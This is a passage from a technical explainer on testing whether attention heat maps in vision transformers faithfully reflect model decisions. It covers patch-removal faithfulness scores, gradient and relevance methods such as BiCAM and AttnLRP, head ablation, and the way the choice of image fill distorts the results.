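The even mask satisfies this, with 0.01 on both sides. The diagonal mask has 0.0324 on the left and 0.0004 on the right, so this head could never produce it. This is a small example of the objection Wiegreffe and Pinter raise.

It rules out this exchange but not every alternative. A PrediNet head outputs 20 numbers (16 differences and four co-ordinates), while its two queries contain 32 numbers. If the windows of an image vary enough, some pairs of queries must therefore give different masks but the same output.

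In a base-size vision transformer, a head has 197 weights for each query and uses them to compute a weighted sum of value vectors, which contains 64 numbers. A change in the weights leaves this output the same if it meets 65 conditions, one for each number and one to keep the weights' total at 1. At least 197 − 65 = 132 independent changes therefore have no effect on the output, although a large change may be impossible because it would make some weight negative. This is true of every such head on every image, so finding another set of weights that gives the same output reveals little about a particular model. However, a query has only 64 numbers, so the head can't produce most of these alternatives, and the count doesn't guarantee that it can produce any.

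### When a token no longer stands for its patch

Attention layers mix content between tokens, so the weight on a token in a deep layer can also be a poor guide to which part of the picture mattered.

In a BiLSTM text model, each word's vector already includes information from the words around it before the attention step. Jain and Wallace also tested a simpler model that processes every word separately before that step. On IMDb reviews, the simpler model's agreement between weights and gradients was about 0.65, compared with 0.37 for the BiLSTM. On the hockey and baseball posts, agreement was about 0.1 for the BiLSTM and 0.65 for the simpler model. The BiLSTM's mixing of information between words is a likely reason for the difference, though the two models also differ in other ways.

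The earlier two-layer rollout example has the same problem. Its last layer gave patch P eight times as much weight as patch Q, although more of what reached the [CLS] token came from Q. Painting over Q would therefore remove more of what the [CLS] token collected than painting over P, even though the bright spot on P correctly shows which token the last layer used most.

Removing a token in the last layer is therefore a different test from removing its patch from the image. Removing the token shows whether the model needs the information the token holds at that layer, wherever it came from, while removing the patch shows whether the model needs that part of the image, however it affects the output. Artefact tokens are an extreme case, because a token on plain sky can hold enough information to identify an aircraft elsewhere in the picture.

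A token can stay linked to its origin after mixing. Weights from a BiLSTM helped Wiegreffe and Pinter's simple network, so those weights must have remained informative about individual words. How well patches keep this link will depend on the model and the layer. The PrediNet avoids the problem because each of its 25 feature vectors depends on only one window.

### Removing patches from the image

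The most common test of a heat map is to remove patches in the order the map ranks them and record how the model's output changes. If the map is good, performance should fall quickly when the most important patches are removed first, but change little until near the end if the least important are removed first.

Take a made-up image of four patches, where the model's probability for the correct class starts at 0.9.

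| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.275 |
| Least important first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.700 |

Subtracting the first area from the second gives a faithfulness score of 0.425. A random ranking would score 0 on average, because reversing a random order gives another random order. A negative score would mean that the patches the map ranks lowest matter more than those it ranks highest.

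Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, used this score to compare their own method, BiCAM, with attention rollout, which combines the attention of all layers into one map. They removed all 196 patches of each photograph one by one by setting their pixels to zero.

| Photographs and method | Least important first | Most important first | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, rollout | 0.4739 | 0.2053 | 0.2685 |
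| ImageNet, BiCAM | 0.5478 | 0.1654 | 0.3824 |
| COCO, rollout | 0.8856 | 0.7052 | 0.1805 |
| COCO, BiCAM | 0.9407 | 0.4997 | 0.4410 |

Rollout does better than a random ranking on both collections, so attention contains some information about which patches matter. BiCAM does better still, especially on COCO, where nearly 80% of its lead over rollout comes from the curve that starts with the patches ranked most important. The model often doesn't need the patches that rollout ranks highest.

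The COCO test used photographs that show objects of two classes. BiCAM draws a separate map for each class, while rollout draws one map for both. If the question is about a zebra and rollout's brightest patches are on an elephant, removing those patches may hardly affect the answer, even if the model used them for something else. The gap between the two methods therefore reflects rollout's lack of class-specific maps as well as how well each method traces information.

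Su and Luo also found that a map's faithfulness, meaning how well it predicts what happens when patches are removed, can conflict with how well it outlines the object. On photographs from PASCAL VOC, smoothing the attention weights more strongly raised BiCAM's faithfulness from 0.463 to 0.490 but lowered the overlap between its maps and the true objects from 0.370 to 0.206. They chose the setting with the better outlines.

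Patch removal also measures the response of the whole model, which limits its use for studying a single head. A head's map may accurately show what that head takes in and still get a low score, because the other 143 heads use different patches. Redundancy can also lower the score. If a photograph shows two dogs and the model needs only one, removing either dog leaves the answer unchanged, even if the model relied on it heavily.

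### What gradients and relevance add

A raw mask doesn't show how the content it selects affects a particular class. Gradient methods add this information, which can change the map. BiCAM, for example, takes the gradient of the class score with respect to a head's output at the [CLS] token. The dot product of this gradient with a patch's value vector gives the patch's effect per unit of attention weight, and multiplying by the weight gives its contribution.

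| Patch | Weight | Effect on the class score per unit of weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.15 | 2 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.05 | −3 | −0.15 |

Patch A dominates the attention map, but B contributes most to the class and C counts against it. A map of weighted lengths would not distinguish support from opposition. BiCAM sums these contributions over all heads and, in a 12-layer model, over the last eight layers. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, its map for the class "tusker" shows the elephant as evidence for the class and the zebra as evidence against it, and the map for "zebra" reverses the two.

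The result is a map of the class score and no longer shows where a head attends. BiCAM also smooths the attention weights before using them, so they differ from the model's own. Su and Luo caution that a negative value describes the effect of a very small change. It doesn't establish that the class score would rise if the zebra were gone.

Relevance methods pass the class score back through the model layer by layer, dividing it among the inputs of each step. In 2021, Chefer and colleagues combined this approach with gradients for use on transformers. Ayyar and colleagues describe the Chefer method as multiplying relevance scores by the gradients of the attention weights, then combining the layers as rollout does.

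AttnLRP (Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) has its own rules for the attention step, which *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) sets out. The head's output is a sum of products, each a weight times a value. AttnLRP splits each product's relevance equally between the weight and the value, so if a product has a relevance of 4, each factor gets 2.

To account for mixing, AttnLRP passes the value's share back to the token that supplied it, and then to the tokens that token drew on in earlier layers. It passes the weight's share back through the softmax, which it approximates as linear near the current scores, and then divides that share between query and key. Parts of the image that influenced where the head attended can therefore receive credit even if the head took no content from them, whereas a raw mask omits this influence.

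But a fuller account of the computation doesn't guarantee a better score. Ayyar and colleagues compared AttnLRP with rollout on photographs of Mexican buildings, using two versions of the removal test. Deletion removes the most important patches first, so a lower area is better, while insertion starts from an empty image and restores those patches first, so a higher area is better. AttnLRP was slightly better than rollout on deletion (0.315 against 0.345) but much worse on insertion (0.552 against 0.848).

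### The case for filtered attention

Ayyar and colleagues made this comparison to defend attention as an explanation. They argue that attention maps remain useful once their filter removes each head's weak values.

| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.345 ± 0.179 | 0.848 ± 0.090 |
| Filtered attention | 0.323 ± 0.169 | 0.867 ± 0.089 |
| Filtered attention with class gradients | 0.282 ± 0.147 | 0.878 ± 0.083 |

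Filtering improved both scores, but by far less than the spread of the results. The gain could still be consistent across photographs, and since both methods explain the same ones, comparing them photograph by photograph would show whether it is. Adding gradients improved the deletion score more. These results support the claims that attention maps are partly faithful and that filtering does not harm them, but give weaker support to the idea that attention is enough on its own.

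Ayyar and colleagues also argue that an explanation should be plausible to people, and they compared the maps with recordings of where people looked while identifying a building's style. The filtered maps predicted these places somewhat better than rollout, with an area under the curve of 0.773 against 0.702, where 0.5 is chance. This agreement makes the maps easier to accept but not more faithful. If a model recognises colonial churches by the colour of the sky, a faithful map has to highlight the sky, where few people would look.

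### Silencing and reversing heads

Researchers can test whether a head matters by ablating it, which means removing its output and observing what changes. Pruning the PrediNet to a few heads that attend to both objects was a test of this type. The experiment that rewarded attention between the right objects instead created an attention pattern and measured whether accuracy rose.

In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) intervened on heads in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a model that answers questions about images. The model has a vector for every word it can write, and they measured how much of the variation in a head's output they could rebuild from the vectors for one topic, such as colours. They picked the heads with the highest share, without using heat maps, and multiplied those heads' outputs by −1.

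Reversing 16 colour heads removed almost all colour words from captions of everyday photographs. "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" became "A small dachshund wearing a sweater". The captions kept more than 80% of their original score for agreement with human descriptions, so the model could still describe the pictures. Multiplying the outputs of 32 selected heads by 5 instead raised the number of words on the chosen topic by more than 60%.

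The controls make this more convincing. Basile and colleagues repeated the intervention on ten random sets of heads, which matched the selected set's number of heads in each layer but included none of the selected heads. On six image classification tasks, reversing the 32 selected heads severely reduced accuracy, while reversing 32 random heads reduced it much less or not at all. The effects also depended on the content of the images. Heads selected for handwritten digits or house numbers also mattered for traffic signs, which often contain numbers.

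Reversing a head is a stronger intervention than removing it. If a head contributes h to a token, removing it changes the token by −h, but reversing it changes the token by −2h. The reversed head then moves the output away from colour words. The reversal shows that later parts of the model respond to the head's output. Setting that output to zero, or to its average over many images, would test whether the model needs the head.

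The selected heads are also in LLaVA's language model, not its image encoder. Basile and colleagues did not use attention maps, so their results show that some heads have specific effects on the answer, but not that a map would identify those heads or explain their effects.

Ablating a head can change the output without showing that the head's map explains the change. For example, silencing the DINOv2 heads that add nearly the same vector to every token changes the final patch tokens, although the bright spot on such a head's map carries little information about the particular picture. Testing the map requires changing the mask while leaving the rest of the head in place. One option is to give all positions equal weight, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did for whole models. If the output stays the same, it doesn't depend on where the head attends, though the head may still matter. Another option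 is to swap in the mask from a different object, which in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* moved the model's answer towards that object.

### Problems with the faithfulness scores

Removal tests have their own weaknesses, because there is no neutral way to remove part of an image. Covering that part with a black square adds a new feature to the image, and the model may change its answer because it wasn't trained on images with black squares.

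Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much this matters. Their model classified breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They tested seven methods of drawing maps and removed patches in different ways, including attention masking, which uses the binary mask of transformer code to hide a patch from every other token and leaves the remaining pixels unchanged. The table gives the deletion areas (lower is better) for four of the seven map methods, all of which use class gradients, and for a random order.

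| Order of removal | Black fill | Filled with the scan's lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Rollout with gradients | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black fill, all the methods look about as good as removing patches in random order. The black was far darker than anything in the scans, so the model's confidence probably collapsed whichever patches were removed first. Attention masking separates the methods from the random order and from one another. Grad-CAM, which weights a model's feature map by class gradients, and rollout with gradients perform best under every type of removal. Their order depends on the fill, but the differences are well within the margins of error.

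Poolpol and colleagues also tested how much of the lead came from knowing the class. They made versions of the gradient methods that average over all classes. This raised the deletion area from 0.336 to 0.475 for Grad-CAM and from 0.336 to 0.409 for rollout with gradients, compared with 0.407 for raw attention from the last layer and 0.413 for ordinary rollout. Without class information, the gradients had no clear advantage over attention. Averaging may weaken a method in other ways too, and the model classified only 57% of the test scans correctly, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models. But the result gives reason to doubt that BiCAM's entire lead over rollout comes from explaining the model's computation better.

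The choice of fill can reverse a result. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* tested classifiers of silicon wafer defects, pairing a small vision transformer with rollout and three other networks with Grad-CAM. When the test replaced pixels with zeros, rollout had the lowest, and therefore best, deletion area, at 0.221 against 0.440 to 0.544 for the others. When the test blurred the pixels instead, rollout's area rose to 0.693, while the best of the others had 0.559.

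Zero stands for "no wafer" in these images, so setting pixels to zero is a natural way to erase a defect. Blurring may leave enough of a compact defect for the model to recognise it, which would penalise a map for marking the defect precisely. This is a good argument for using zeros on wafer images, but not on photographs, where zero usually means black or mid-grey. In the same paper, rollout's maps had the worst deletion area of the four on photographs of industrial products, but overlapped best with the true defects.

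Some scores fail to distinguish the methods. Nishankar and colleagues compared 13 ways of drawing maps on eight image models. For one measure, faithfulness correlation, they altered random sets of pixels and checked whether the model's output changed more when the map gave those pixels high values. The average scores ranged only from −0.072 to 0.085, where 1 is perfect agreement. A statistical test across the eight models found no evidence that any method was better than another (p = 0.57).

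The settings probably explain much of this. Nishankar and colleagues altered 224 pixels at a time, less than 0.5% of the image and less than the area of one 16×16-pixel patch. Changing so few scattered pixels may hardly affect the model. To save time, they also ran 20 trials per image instead of the usual 100. A correlation based on 20 trials varies by about 1/√19 = 0.23 through chance alone, almost exactly the spread they found between images. They therefore limit their conclusion to these settings. The result casts doubt on this way of computing the score, but it doesn't show that all 13 methods are equally faithful.

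Their results for rollout show why no single measure is enough. On the base-size vision transformer, rollout was the most stable method: its maps changed least when the image was altered slightly. But they were stable because they were almost even, which left little in them that could change. The brightest point was inside the box around the object in 64% of photographs, compared with 61% for a random point.

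The table lists common claims about a heat map and a test for each. Tests that remove patches should include a random removal order and more than one type of removal.

| Claim | Test needed | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The head takes most of its content from the bright patch | Multiply each weight by the length of its value vector | Other patches contribute more |
| The model relies on that part of the image | Remove the patch from the image, with other patches of the same size as a control | The output changes no more than for the other patches |
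| The map ranks patches by their importance to the model | Remove patches from both ends of the ranking | The two curves are no further apart than for a random ranking |
| The model needs this head | Set the head's output to zero or to its average, and do the same to random heads in the same layer | The effect is no larger than for the random heads |
| It matters where the head attends | Replace its mask with equal weights or with a mask from another object | The output stays the same |
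| The map explains why the model chose this class | Draw the map for a rival class and remove the patches that each map marks | The maps are the same, or removing either set affects both classes equally |
| Only this pattern of attention could have produced the predictions | Train another model to make the same predictions with different attention | The new model succeeds, and its weights are equally useful to a simpler model |
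| One method's maps are more faithful than another's | Compare them with the same class information and several types of removal | The lead disappears or changes sides |
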